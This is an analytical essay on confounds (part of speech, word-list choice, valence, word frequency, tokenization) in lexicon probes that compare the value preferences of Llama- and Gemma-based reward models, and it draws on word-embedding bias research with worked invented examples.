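Part of speech is a confound that can be easy to miss when words are listed by meaning. Verbs describe actions, and agency is about acting. In *Verbs are associated with agency*, Pietraszkiewicz and Formanowicz (2023) used existing word databases to show that people rate verbs as more agentic than nouns. They also found that, in large collections of text, writers who use more verbs use more agentic words but not more communal ones.

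The association between verbs and agency does not depend on what the verbs mean. Formanowicz, Roessel and colleagues (2017), in *Verbs as linguistic markers of agency*, invented Polish words that shared a meaningless stem and differed only in their grammatical endings. English equivalents would be "to lann", "lannitive" and "lanniness". In three experiments, participants associated the verbs with agency, but not the adjectives or nouns. They did not associate any of the three word types with communion. The researchers also searched large collections of Polish and German text for words naming groups that people stereotype as agentic. A verb was 1.38 times as likely to come directly after a word for men as after a word for women in Polish, and 1.14 times as likely in German.

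A question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" calls for a noun, so "achievement" is a grammatical answer but "achieve" is not. Suppose that 40% of the agency words and 20% of the communion words are verbs, and that being a verb lowers a word's score by 10 percentile ranks in a Gemma model and 5 in a Llama model. Verbs then lower the Gemma model's agency average by 4 ranks and its communion average by 2, which adds 2 ranks to its category contrast (communion minus agency). In the Llama model they add only 1. The Gemma model will therefore seem one rank more communal than the Llama model because it penalizes ungrammatical answers more.

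Two parts of the 2026 study limit this explanation. The main analysis used nouns, so there is no difference between verbs and nouns if the 101 unexplained words are nouns too. "Achieve" is also just as ungrammatical when the question asks for the worst thing ever, so a simple penalty for verbs would not reverse when the question does. Christian and colleagues concluded that reward models are insensitive to grammar because the vocabulary search data, which include verbs and adjectives, showed similar trends. This does not fully follow, because the trends could stay the same even if every verb lost some ranks. Comparing pairs such as "achieve" and "achievement" within each model would test sensitivity to grammar directly.

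If verbs express much of the agency in language, restricting the list to nouns removes more from the agency list than from the communion list, and the remaining nouns may represent agency less well than the full dictionary does.

The nouns also differ in kind. Many of the study's example communion nouns refer to people or groups of people, such as "friends", "neighbors", "teachers" and "families", while the agency examples are mostly abstractions like "success", "capability" and "accuracy". "Teachers" is a slightly strange answer to a question about the greatest *thing*, and this could affect one base model more than another. Like a penalty for verbs, the effect would probably not reverse when the question is reversed, but it could change the size of the gap.

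### How the choice of words can decide the result

Researchers who study word embeddings have argued about word lists for years. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. Words from similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

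The best-known test for bias in embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It takes two lists of target words, A and B, and two lists of attribute words, X and Y. The association of a single word w with the attributes is

$$s(w, X, Y) = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}\cos(w, x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}\cos(w, y)$$

and the effect size compares the two target lists:

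$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{w \in A}\, s(w,X,Y) - \operatorname{mean}_{w \in B}\, s(w,X,Y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s(w,X,Y) \text{ over all words in A and B}}$$

In this invented example, the targets are two communion words and two agency words, and the attributes are lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

| Target word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | s |
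|---|---|---|---|
| love | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| family | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| freedom | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| skill | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The communion words average 0.25 and the agency words 0.05, a difference of 0.20. Dividing by the standard deviation of the four values, 0.112, gives an effect size of 1.79, close to the maximum of 2 for lists of equal length. An effect size this high means that the two lists separate cleanly. It doesn't mean that the associations are large, because the effect size would still be 1.79 if every value of s were a hundred times smaller.

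Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) showed an extreme case of this weakness in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, using lists of one word each. The standard deviation of two values is half the distance between them, so the effect size must be 2 or −2, whatever the words are. A researcher can then choose attribute words that give the preferred sign. In their embedding, "door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results are highly significant under WEAT. For "dog" and "cat", one choice of attributes gives the maximum effect size from a difference of only 0.001. Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that WEAT can give wrong results when the attribute words differ in frequency.

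One-word lists are an extreme case, and contriving a result is much harder with 82 or 162 words that other people selected. But the 2026 study does use one word per category when it tests whether the difference between the base models extends across sizes. Christian and colleagues compared "Freedom" and "Love" in 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, using the weighted log-probability score from the authority experiment. In all 21, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" relative to "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

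The Freedom and Love comparison is strong evidence about two words that had already stood out in the 2025 study. Other words from the same categories can give the opposite result. When the researchers compared a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, "Friend" scored 0.062 in the Llama direction and "Choice" scored 0.00007 in the Gemma direction. Using "Friend" to represent communion and "Choice" to represent agency would make the Llama model seem the communal one. That conclusion would be unreasonable, since the score for "Choice" is almost zero and the 82 nouns show the opposite pattern in the smaller models where the researchers tested them. But the Freedom and Love comparison also uses only two words, and its 21 repetitions vary only the models.

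Antoniak and Mimno (2021) made a broader criticism in *Bad Seeds*, which traced the origins of seed words (the hand-picked words that define a concept in a bias measurement) used in earlier research. Researchers often reuse seeds developed in another context, and properties of the seeds other than the intended concept can affect the measurement. *Bad Seeds* therefore recommends documenting and evaluating seeds before relying on them.

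The Big Two list is better than most seed lists in this respect, because its compilers documented how they built it and could not have known how a reward model would score its words. The hand completion of the stems most needs the same safeguards. A second team could complete the stems independently, without seeing any scores, and rerun the analysis. If the gap between Llama and Gemma changed much, some of it would be due to the choice of words.

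## Sentiment

Comparing "best" with "worst" questions controls for valence less well than for any other possible confound. How much of the agency and communion result valence explains depends on how strongly the Llama and Gemma reward models respond to pleasantness and how much the two word lists differ in pleasantness.

### How scores follow sentiment

In 2025, Christian and colleagues found that scores follow sentiment in two lexicons: AFINN-111, which rates words on a scale, and BING, which only labels them as positive or negative. In both, they also found that scores for the "greatest thing ever" question varied more among positive words than among negative ones.

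The researchers fitted separate lines to the positive and the negative words. The line for positive words was steeper in eight of the ten models under "greatest" and in nine under "best", so a step from a mildly pleasant word to a very pleasant one usually changes the score more than an equal step between two unpleasant words.

The effect of the "worst" question on steepness was less consistent. On average the line for negative words became the steeper one, but only five of the ten models showed this individually. Christian and colleagues compare the pattern with an experiment in which people chose between an exciting holiday with many attractions and drawbacks and a plainer one with few of either. People tended to pick the exciting holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel.

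Many tokens score badly on both the "best" and the "worst" question, including program code and the names of ethnic and religious groups, so reward models do not treat the two words as exact opposites. A few tokens score well on both, such as "sonder" and noncommittal answers like "depends". In one Llama model, "recursion" and "Belgium" are among the top five tokens by the sum of the two scores.

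The models seem to penalize any mention of the groups. The group names get low scores as answers to the "worst" question, so the models do not simply treat these names as unpleasant.

### Sentiment in full answers

Reward models also respond to sentiment in answers of ordinary length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much changing only the sentiment of an answer changes its score. Subtracting the average score of negative answers from that of positive ones doesn't isolate this effect if the negative answers also contain more typing errors, because the difference then includes the effect of the errors. A lexicon probe makes the same kind of comparison, subtracting one labelled group's average from another's.

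The researchers instead asked GPT-4o to rewrite each answer with the opposite sentiment and change nothing else. Because GPT-4o also tidied the text, they had it rewrite the new version back to the original sentiment and compared the two rewrites, so that both texts had been tidied.

They tested the method on a property that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the errors. Rewritten again to start with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests a two-point penalty for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites correctly suggests none.

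When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, sentiment had a larger effect than the simple averages had indicated, and length, complexity and helpfulness had smaller ones. The response to sentiment is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one-word questions, but this result does not show whether Gemma reward models respond more strongly to sentiment than Llama ones.

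### An invented example with four words

Suppose two reward models, G and L, score words by valence and one other property, such as familiarity, but not by agency or communion. Model G gives five points for each unit of valence, and model L gives one. Both models add these points under "best" questions and subtract them under "worst" questions. The other property adds the same number of points in both models and under both types of question.

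All the numbers in the table are invented. The communion words have an average valence of 3 and the agency words an average of 2. The other property averages 4 in both categories. Ranks are in brackets, starting from the lowest score.

| Word | Category | Valence | Other points | G, "best" | L, "best" | G, "worst" | L, "worst" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | communion | 4 | 0 | 20 (4) | 4 (1) | −20 (1) | −4 (1) |
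| friends | communion | 2 | 8 | 18 (2) | 10 (4) | −2 (3) | 6 (4) |
| success | agency | 3 | 4 | 19 (3) | 7 (3) | −11 (2) | 1 (2) |
| skill | agency | 1 | 4 | 9 (1) | 5 (2) | −1 (4) | 3 (3) |

The category contrasts, communion minus agency, are as follows.

| | "Best" | "Worst" |
|---|---|---|
| Model G, scores | +5 | −5 |
| Model L, scores | +1 | −1 |
| G minus L, scores | +4 | −4 |
| Model G, ranks | +1 | −1 |
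| Model L, ranks | 0 | 0 |
| G minus L, ranks | +1 | −1 |

Under "best" questions, model G ranks communion words higher and agency words lower than model L does. Under "worst" questions, both differences reverse. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026, with the Gemma models behaving like model G and the Llama models like model L. In this example, the pattern comes entirely from the unequal weights on valence. The weights are far apart because a small difference might not change the ranks of only four words. With hundreds of words, a smaller difference would also shift the averages.

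### Why ranks do not remove the problem

Ranks remove differences of scale, but model G is not a stretched copy of model L, because only its weight on valence is larger.

Models G and L rank "love" and "friends" in opposite orders because valence has a different weight in each. "Love" is two units higher in valence, and "friends" gets eight more points from the other property. Those two units are worth ten points in model G, which puts "love" first, but only two points in model L, which puts "friends" first. The ranks still reflect how much valence counts relative to everything else that affects the order.

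In general, let $b$ be the points a model gives per unit of valence, $\sigma_x$ the standard deviation of valence across the words, and $\sigma_u$ the standard deviation of the rest of the score. If the rest of the score is unrelated to valence, the correlation between score and valence is

$$\rho = \frac{b\,\sigma_x}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_u^2}}$$

If $\sigma_x = 1$, $b = 2$ and $\sigma_u = 2$, the correlation between valence and score is 0.71. Doubling every score doubles both $b$ and $\sigma_u$, so the correlation doesn't change. Halving only $b$, the weight on valence, lowers it to 0.45. When scores roughly follow a bell curve, the rank advantage of a more pleasant list grows with this correlation, so two models with different correlations will show different rank contrasts.

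The formula also shows that valence alone cannot produce a gap in ranks. If nothing else affected the scores, $\sigma_u$ would be zero, the correlation would be 1 for any positive weight, and both models would rank the words identically under "best" questions. Valence can create a difference between the families only if it counts for more, relative to other properties, in one family than in the other.

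### How unequal are the lists?

Research on people gives some reason to expect the communion words to be more pleasant. Abele and colleagues wanted to separate content from valence and frequency, so they started with 304 personality adjectives and, after several pretests, kept 69 that clearly differed in content and ranged widely in valence. In Belgium, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States, 548 people then rated these words for agency, communion and valence.

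More communal words tended to be more pleasant, but more agentic words did not. Word frequency was barely related to either rating. The researchers proposed sets of agentic and communal words from the 69 adjectives that do not differ in valence or frequency.

The Big Two nouns may not follow the same pattern as adjectives that describe people. In *Can valence and origin of emotional words influence the assessments*, an experiment on how words affect judgments of ambiguous stimuli, positive words raised ratings of both warmth and competence, which are closely related to communion and agency. This also suggests that pleasantness is not tied to communion alone.

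Christian and colleagues (2026) report no valence ratings for the Big Two words and no analysis that adjusts for valence, so the size of the imbalance between the lists is unknown. That size affects whether valence could plausibly explain a gap between the families. Suppose the gap is 4 percentile ranks. If the communion words are 2 points more pleasant on average, valence would explain the whole gap if its effect differed between the families by 2 ranks per point. If they are only 0.2 points more pleasant, the effect would have to differ by 20 ranks per point, which is hard to believe. Pleasantness ratings exist for nearly 14,000 English words, so finding the averages for 162 nouns should not take long.

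### Is valence a nuisance or part of a value?

Adjusting for valence makes sense only if valence is distinct from the value the probe is meant to measure. Christian and colleagues' 2025 rankings, made by subtracting each token's "worst" score from its "best" score, give a reason to treat valence as a nuisance. The top twenty tokens in two of the Llama models include "pizza", "chocolate", "kittens" and "bacon", which are pleasant things but not evidence that the models hold values concerning them. If "love" scores well for the same reason as "pizza", calling its score a preference for communion is misleading.

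People probably find the word "friendship" pleasant in large part because they value friendship. Valence ratings therefore partly measure human values, and a reward model that had learned to value relationships as people do would give scores that follow the ratings. Adjusting for valence would remove some of the preference the researcher was looking for.

In an extreme case, adjusting for valence could remove a real preference entirely. Suppose a model gives four points to any word about relationships and none to any other word. People rate the two communion words in the test at 3 for valence and the two agency words at 1. A line that rises by two points per unit of valence fits all four scores perfectly, so a researcher who subtracts it will find no preference for communion, even though the model responds to nothing else. Scoring "pizza" would reveal the mistake. If people also rate "pizza"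 at 3, the line predicts four points, but the model gives it none.

Restricting the lists to equally pleasant words carries a similar risk. If communion words are more pleasant on average, the restriction may discard "love" and "friendship" and keep the communion words that people feel lukewarm about, along with the agency words they like best. The lists would be balanced, but the communion list might no longer represent what people value about relationships.

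Adjustment can also change how the two categories relate. *Navigating Motivation*, a study of how people sort words among seven motives, notes that much of the literature treats agency and communion as independent, whereas Abele and colleagues found a negative relation once they controlled for valence. A likely reason is that pleasant words of both kinds express general approval, which offsets the opposition between them. Abele and colleagues also suggested another reason, that they had chosen words to keep the two dimensions apart. If general approval is the reason, an adjusted probe compares two categories that are more opposed than those psychologists usually describe.

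The unadjusted contrast is more useful for predicting how a reward model will influence a chatbot, because training uses the whole score, whatever produced it. The adjusted contrast shows whether the families differ by more than their responses to pleasantness would predict. If the gap remains after adjustment with accurate ratings, valence does not fully explain it. If the gap disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the adjustment may have removed either a confound or part of a value preference.

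### Evidence against a pure valence account

The gaps between Gemma and Llama models for authority, loyalty and sanctity words keep their direction when the question changes from "best" to "worst". This is the clearest evidence that something besides valence separates the two families. Christian and colleagues found that the gap for care words does reverse, with Gemma models ranking these words higher under "best" questions and Llama models ranking them higher under "worst" questions.

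Valence alone cannot produce this mixture if its effect is roughly linear. For a given question, the difference between the families' responses to valence is the same for every list, so if it changes sign for some lists, it should do so for all of them. Valence could still explain the results for agency, communion and care while something else explains the rest.

The top-ranked words are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The Gemma models' top answers include "Love", "Compassion" and "Harmony", while the Llama models' include "Freedom" and "Opportunity". All five words are pleasant, so their order must depend on something besides a preference for pleasant words alone. But the four-word example shows that a different weight on valence can reorder pleasant words when another property also contributes to the score.

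The valence account also requires the Gemma models to respond more strongly to pleasantness than the Llama models do, and the evidence for this is mixed. The slurs and violent words at the bottom of one Gemma model's ranking support it. But the lists full of words like "pizza" and "kittens" come from Llama models, and when the "freedom" model's tokens are ranked by "best" score minus "worst" score, "kindness" and "HOME" come ahead of "freedom". The top twenty tokens are too few to measure how strongly a model family responds, but they do not suggest that Llama models are indifferent to pleasant things.

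The base models offer another small piece of evidence. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model give to one-word answers. "Hope", "Life" and "Connection" were more probable under Gemma, while "Beauty" and "Friend" were more probable under Llama. "Connection" doesn't seem like a more pleasant word than "Beauty".

The same team's Qwen-based reward model also fits the valence account poorly. It leans towards communion more than their Gemma model does, so on that account its top-ranked words should be cheerful. Early in training, its top five tokens were "Instruction", "Giving", "Learning", "Information" and "Understanding". By the end, they included "help", "Create" and a fragment of "merchantability". Most of these words have more to do with helping and teaching than with pleasure.

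The size of the gap between the families under "worst" questions is also slight evidence against valence as the cause. Most of the Big Two words quoted in the study are pleasant, and in half of the ten models, the scores of pleasant words depend less on valence than those of unpleasant words under these questions. If valence caused the gap, the gap should therefore shrink under "worst" questions, unless the other influences on these words weaken too. But Christian and colleagues report nearly the same effect sizes throughout.

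The token scores from the 2025 search are public, so researchers could test the valence account directly without computing new ones. They could estimate how strongly ranks depend on valence in each of the four Gemma and six Llama models, then check whether the two families differ under both questions as the account requires.

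## Word frequency

Pleasant English words tend to be common, so a reward model that responds only to pleasantness will also seem to favour common words. In 2025, Christian and colleagues tried to separate the two properties. They took word counts from a reference work based on the British National Corpus, a collection of late twentieth-century British English, and regressed each model's scores on the logarithm of a word's count. They then added each word's sentiment rating to the regression, so that the slope for frequency compares common and rare words of equal pleasantness.

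The table gives the number of models, out of ten, in which more common words scored significantly higher.

| Question | Frequency alone | Sentiment held constant |
|---|---|---|
| "Best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "Greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "Worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

The number of significant slopes does not show how steep they are. "Best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same thing and produce highly correlated scores, so the difference between two models with significant slopes and five suggests that several slopes are close to the significance threshold. Frequency also has little effect on which words rank highest, since both the obscure "sonder" and "LOVE" in capitals rank high.

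### Why pleasant words are common

In *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1965) had 100 students choose the more favourable word in 154 pairs of opposites. In 126 pairs, most students chose the more common word. "Happiness", for example, appeared 761 times in the word count he used and "unhappiness" 49 times. Among 555 adjectives that describe people, the correlation between likeability and the logarithm of frequency was 0.83.

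The link between valence and frequency is weaker in more varied sets of words. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, used 1,034 English words spread evenly from unpleasant to pleasant and took their frequencies from about a trillion words of web text. Valence and log frequency correlated at 0.37, and controlling for word length hardly changed this. The strength of a word's emotion, whether pleasant or unpleasant, was almost unrelated to its frequency.

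*Positivity of the English language* (Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues, 2011) found a much weaker link between positivity and frequency. It took the 5,000 most common words from each of Twitter, Google Books, *The New York Times* and song lyrics. Depending on the source, 64% to 79% of the words were positive, but the most common were hardly more positive than the rest. The strongest correlation between happiness ratings and frequency rank, found for Twitter, had a magnitude of 0.10. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, Clark and Desu, 2014) extended the approach to ten languages and also found that the surplus of positive words was largely independent of frequency.

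Garcia and colleagues argued that Kloumann and colleagues had not screened their online raters, who may have tended to agree by default. Kloumann and colleagues argued that words selected for their meaning do not represent the language. The choice of words probably accounts for some of the disagreement, since a list of only the most common words covers a narrower range of frequencies, which usually weakens a correlation. In *Keeping it cool*, Warriner and Kuperman returned to the dispute with a larger set of ratings and found a positive correlation that varied with genre. They mention two common explanations, that life is mostly good and that positive communication has social benefits.

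The Big Two dictionary and the sentiment lexicons are lists of words that people selected for meaning, so the figure of 0.37 is probably the better guide for them. Its effect on the regressions is easy to calculate. With every variable in standard deviations, the slope for frequency alone is

$$\beta_{alone} = \beta_{freq} + r\,\beta_{val}$$

where $\beta_{freq}$ is the frequency slope with valence held constant, $\beta_{val}$ is the valence slope with frequency held constant, and $r$ is the correlation between valence and log frequency. The table uses $r = 0.37$ and invented slopes.

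| Question | $\beta_{freq}$ | $\beta_{val}$ | $\beta_{alone}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Best" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| "Worst" | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.08 |

Ignoring valence triples the frequency slope for "best" and halves it for "worst". In the 2025 study, adjusting for sentiment likewise lowers the number of significant slopes for both positive questions and raises it for the negative one. Much of the apparent preference for common words under positive questions is therefore probably a response to pleasant words. Under "worst", the response to unpleasant words seems to have hidden part of a real frequency effect.

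Adding a covariate with a correlation of 0.37 widens a slope's margin of error by only about 8%, which cannot explain a fall from ten models to two. A smaller sample might contribute, because the adjusted regression can include only words that have a sentiment rating.

The overlap also affects the valence slopes, which Christian and colleagues estimated without adjusting for frequency. In the invented example, their method would give a valence slope of 0.32 instead of 0.30 for "best" and −0.14 instead of −0.20 for "worst".

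### Exposure or leakage

Christian and colleagues compare their result with the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. They also suspect that the reward model retains some of its base model's tendency to give common words higher probabilities, which the base model learned by predicting text in pretraining. This would raise the scores of common words for reasons unrelated to what people prefer.

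Leakage could be the cause of the pattern that the comparison with people describes, so both could be right. Their predictions differ only if the comparison literally means that seeing a word often is enough to raise its score.

Zajonc also had to separate cause from effect. American students' liking for seven vegetables matched farm production almost perfectly, but farmers may grow more corn because people like it. He therefore controlled exposure by having participants see and pronounce invented words up to 25 times each. They then guessed whether each "Turkish adjective" meant something good or bad. The words shown most often varied between participants, so the sound of a word could not explain the result. All 12 words got better ratings when shown more often, and so did all but one of the Chinese characters in another version of the experiment. Another team found no such effect with familiar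 English words. Zajonc thought this unsurprising, because ten more exposures add little to the thousands a reader has already had.

Researchers could run the same experiment on a language model. They would insert invented words into neutral text at different frequencies, continue the base model's training on that text, and build a reward model from the result. A second run would swap the frequencies. If exposure alone raises scores, the more frequent words should score higher even though they never appeared as the answer to a question. If next-word predictions affect the scores, a word's score should rise only to the extent that the added training made the base model more likely to give that word as the answer.

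One test that needs only existing models is to add the base model's log-probability for each answer to the regression. If there is leakage, log-probability should be a better predictor than word frequency. The leakage cannot be complete, because "The" and "A" rank high in many of the Gemma log-probability lists but are not among the reward models' top answers.

The saved checkpoints from the 2026 study by Christian and colleagues would also help distinguish leakage from an effect of the preference data. If leakage causes the frequency slope, the slope should be steepest early in training and then shrink. If the slope grows instead, it comes from the preference data, perhaps because people chose plainly worded answers. Leakage should also be stronger in three of the ten published models, because their developer's method preserves the base model's ability to generate text.

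Leakage would also affect the finished chatbot. In the standard theory of RLHF, training multiplies the base model's probability for an answer, $\pi_{base}$, by $\exp(\lambda r)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training follows it. Suppose the reward is $u + k\log\pi_{base}$, where $u$ reflects people's preferences and $k$ is the amount of leakage. The trained model's probability for an answer is then

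$$\pi \propto \pi_{base}^{\,1+\lambda k}\,\exp(\lambda u)$$

If $\lambda k = 0.5$, an answer that was four times as probable as an equally good alternative becomes eight times as probable. This fits Christian and colleagues' 2025 suggestion that the frequency effect may contribute to chatbots' generic wording.

### Experiments with word embeddings

Researchers have studied the effect of frequency more directly in word embeddings, the vectors behind tests such as WEAT, because they can train new embeddings on text they have altered. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled the words of English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion of them. Each word kept its frequency but had random neighbours, so no word had any real association with men or women.

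One study measured gender bias as a word's average cosine similarity to eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", minus its average similarity to eight male words. This bias should have been zero in shuffled text, but common words leaned male, strongly so if they occurred more than about 10,000 times. One embedding method, GloVe, also made rare words lean female. The likely reason is that embeddings give common words similar vectors regardless of meaning, and "he" is over three times as common in Wikipedia as "she".

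The researchers also tried a measure based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which uses counts of neighbouring words instead of vectors:

$$\text{bias}(x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{female words})}{P(x \mid \text{male words})}$$

Here $P(x \mid \text{female words})$ is the probability of finding the word x near a female word. Each probability is relative to the number of female or male words, so a greater number of "he"s does not by itself raise the result. The average PMI bias did not clearly depend on word frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout and was noisy for rare words.

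In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted sentences containing "he" until its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while "she" lost only about 7% of its occurrences. The deletions were random, so "he" still appeared in the same kinds of context. Yet with the embedding method GloVe, "war" and "battle" switched from leaning male to leaning female and could seem more female than "hostess", while "lioness" could seem more male than "wrestler". With FastText, every word leaned female once "he" was rare enough. With skip-gram, the distortion mainly affected common words. The researchers found similar distortions when they compared "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor".

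Frequency can also produce convincing correlations with social data, as van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) found in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*. They trained embeddings on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and used WEAT to measure how much more closely pleasant words were associated with typically White names than with typically Black ones. The scores correlated with all five of their measures of racial attitudes and segregation, even when they adjusted for poverty, education, population and region. None remained significant once they adjusted for how common the Black names were relative to the White ones.

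This adjustment reduced the coefficient for implicit bias, which psychologists measure through reaction times, from 0.23 to 0.06. The coefficient for residential segregation shrank only from −0.19 to −0.12, so name frequency does not explain all five correlations equally well. Three of the original correlations had the wrong sign for a measure of prejudice. For instance, areas with more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores.

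Van Loon and colleagues explain that Black names are rare in tweets from places where few Black people live, and that embeddings tend to put rare words near unpleasant ones. They cite Dodds and colleagues for the link between frequency and pleasantness, although the correlation that Garcia and colleagues measured would support it better.

### What carries over to reward models

Tests for gender bias in word embeddings compare similarities between words, so the rarity of "he" alone could make "war" seem female. A lexicon probe uses reward scores instead of similarities, so it has no counterpart to "he". The differences between GloVe and the other embedding methods therefore reveal little about reward models.

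Word frequency could also affect a reward score through the vector that represents the question and answer. The reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of that vector's entries. In the 2022 study, the two directions in which embeddings varied most were closely tied to word frequency. If a reward model's vectors also encode frequency, it will affect the score unless the weights cancel its effect. Preference training can correct those weights only to the extent that relying on frequency leads to wrong predictions on the training comparisons.

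The result about controls applies more directly to lexicon probes. Van Loon and colleagues found that a long list of social and economic controls did not remove the false correlations, but controlling for the frequency of the test words removed most of them. A lexicon probe likewise needs to control for the frequency of its agency and communion words.

As a rough equivalent of testing on shuffled text, a researcher could replace each agency and communion noun with a neutral noun of the same frequency, such as "gravel" or "margin", and repeat the measurement. If the gap between the Llama and Gemma models remained, a preference for communion could not explain it.

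### How large the effect would have to be

The 2026 study reports no adjustment for word frequency, so this example has to use invented numbers in the confound formula, with log frequency in place of valence. Suppose that under "best" questions, the communion-minus-agency contrast is 4 percentile ranks higher for Gemma than for Llama. The table shows how much steeper Gemma's slope must be than Llama's for frequency to explain the whole gap.

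| Communion words, compared with agency words | Difference in log frequency (base 10) | Required difference in slopes, in ranks per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as common | 0.10 | 41 |
| Twice as common | 0.30 | 13 |
| Five times as common | 0.70 | 6 |
| Ten times as common | 1.00 | 4 |

Percentile ranks spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. If log frequency has a standard deviation of 0.7 across the words, a difference of 13 ranks per tenfold increase in frequency is about 0.32 in standardized units. This difference between the two families would be larger than the whole valence slope in the earlier example. If average frequency differed tenfold between the lists, a standardized difference of 0.10 would be enough, but an imbalance that large seems unlikely because both lists include everyday words, such as "friends" and "decision".

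For word frequency to also produce the reversal under "worst" questions, the difference between the Llama and Gemma slopes would have to change sign. If communion words are twice as common, the Llama slope would have to rise by about 27 ranks more than the Gemma slope between the two questions. If agency words are twice as common, the Gemma slope would have to rise by that much more.

With sentiment held constant, eight of the ten models have a significant slope under "worst". Only six of the ten are Llama models, so at least two of the eight must be Gemma models. The effect therefore occurs in both families, though it could still be stronger in one and explain part of the gap under one type of question.

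### Which word counts to use

These calculations assume that each word has one correct frequency, but Llama and Gemma were trained on different collections of text, and neither collection resembles the British National Corpus. Their developers have disclosed little about what the collections contain. In 2025, Christian and colleagues wrote that poorly documented training data makes reward models' behaviour harder to explain.

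Word counts vary with the source. In Kloumann and colleagues' data, "rainbows" and "kissing" are among the 5,000 most common words only in song lyrics, and "punishment" only in Google Books. Still, a rough count captures much of the variation in word frequency. Zajonc cites a study in which students' guesses of word frequency correlated at around 0.80 with a count based on publications from about twenty years earlier. But a correlation of 0.80 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, so adjusting for an imperfect count usually removes only part of a frequency effect.

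Different training texts also change the confound formula, because the imbalance between the lists may differ from one base model to the other. If $\Delta_G$ and $\Delta_L$ are the differences in average log frequency between communion and agency words in the two training texts, the bias becomes

$$b_G\,\Delta_G - b_L\,\Delta_L$$

Even if word frequency has the same effect on rank in both model families, the comparison can be biased when their training texts differ in word frequency. Suppose a word gains 10 ranks in both families for each tenfold increase in frequency. If communion words are twice as common as agency words in Gemma's training text but equally common in Llama's, the Gemma models will seem about 3 ranks more communal than the Llama models. Reversing the question would not reverse this bias as long as the frequency effect stayed the same.

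As with valence, it is debatable whether researchers should remove this kind of difference. A base model trained on more text about friendship and family may have acquired communal values from the same passages that made those words common. Adjusting for word frequency in that model's training text could remove part of the inherited value that the 2026 study was designed to find. Adjusting for frequency in general English carries less of this risk, but it does not remove any advantage a word gets merely from being common in one model's training text.

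Researchers without access to the training text could estimate a word's frequency by averaging the probability the base model gives it across many neutral passages. The word's probability as an answer to the question about the greatest thing would not be a suitable control. The base models' log-probabilities show the same agency and communion pattern as the reward scores, including the reversal, so adjusting for them would remove the difference under study, whether it comes from values or from word frequency.

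## Tokenization and length

Word frequency also affects which words a researcher can probe. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually gets its vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Common words end up as single tokens while rare words stay in pieces, so an exhaustive search of single tokens misses most rare words.

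"Sonder" is an exception. Gemma's vocabulary probably includes this obscure English coinage only because the same letters spell a French verb and a German prefix.

### Words that fit into one token

Comparing models only on words that are single tokens in each model's vocabulary leaves 82 of the 162 Big Two nouns. Dropping the other 80 can change the result even if no score changes. Suppose a Llama model gives common agency nouns an average percentile rank of 60 and an equal number of rare ones 40, while a Gemma model gives both groups 50. Both models average 50 over all the agency nouns, but without the rare ones, the Llama model appears to favour agency more than the Gemma model does, by 10 percentile points.

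The overlap between the full vocabularies is also limited. When Christian and colleagues ranked tokens for small Llama and Gemma models in 2026, the list ended at 85,517, apparently the number of tokens the two share. That is two-thirds of Llama's vocabulary and one-third of Gemma's. Using each model's own tokens would retain more words, but the models would then score different ones. *The Dialect Tax* (2026), for example, extracts the tokens found in only one of two English dialects separately for each tokenizer.

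The new scores for the 162 nouns in the main analysis of reward models probably include words of several tokens, since, according to the appendix, the older vocabulary search data had to exclude them. If so, up to 80 of the nouns were split by at least one model family's tokenizer. Split words might score lower, and Gemma's larger vocabulary should split fewer words than Llama's does. But a fixed penalty for split words would not reverse when the question is reversed, as the agency and communion gaps do.

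### Capitals, spaces and ranks

A word with a space in front is a different token from the same word without one, but the space hardly changes the reward models' scores. Christian and colleagues' 2025 list of top tokens for the "freedom" model includes six words that appear twice with the same spelling, and the two copies of each word have equal scores. The "love" model's list has eight such pairs. Six have equal scores, and the other two each differ by 0.03, the smallest step between scores in that range.

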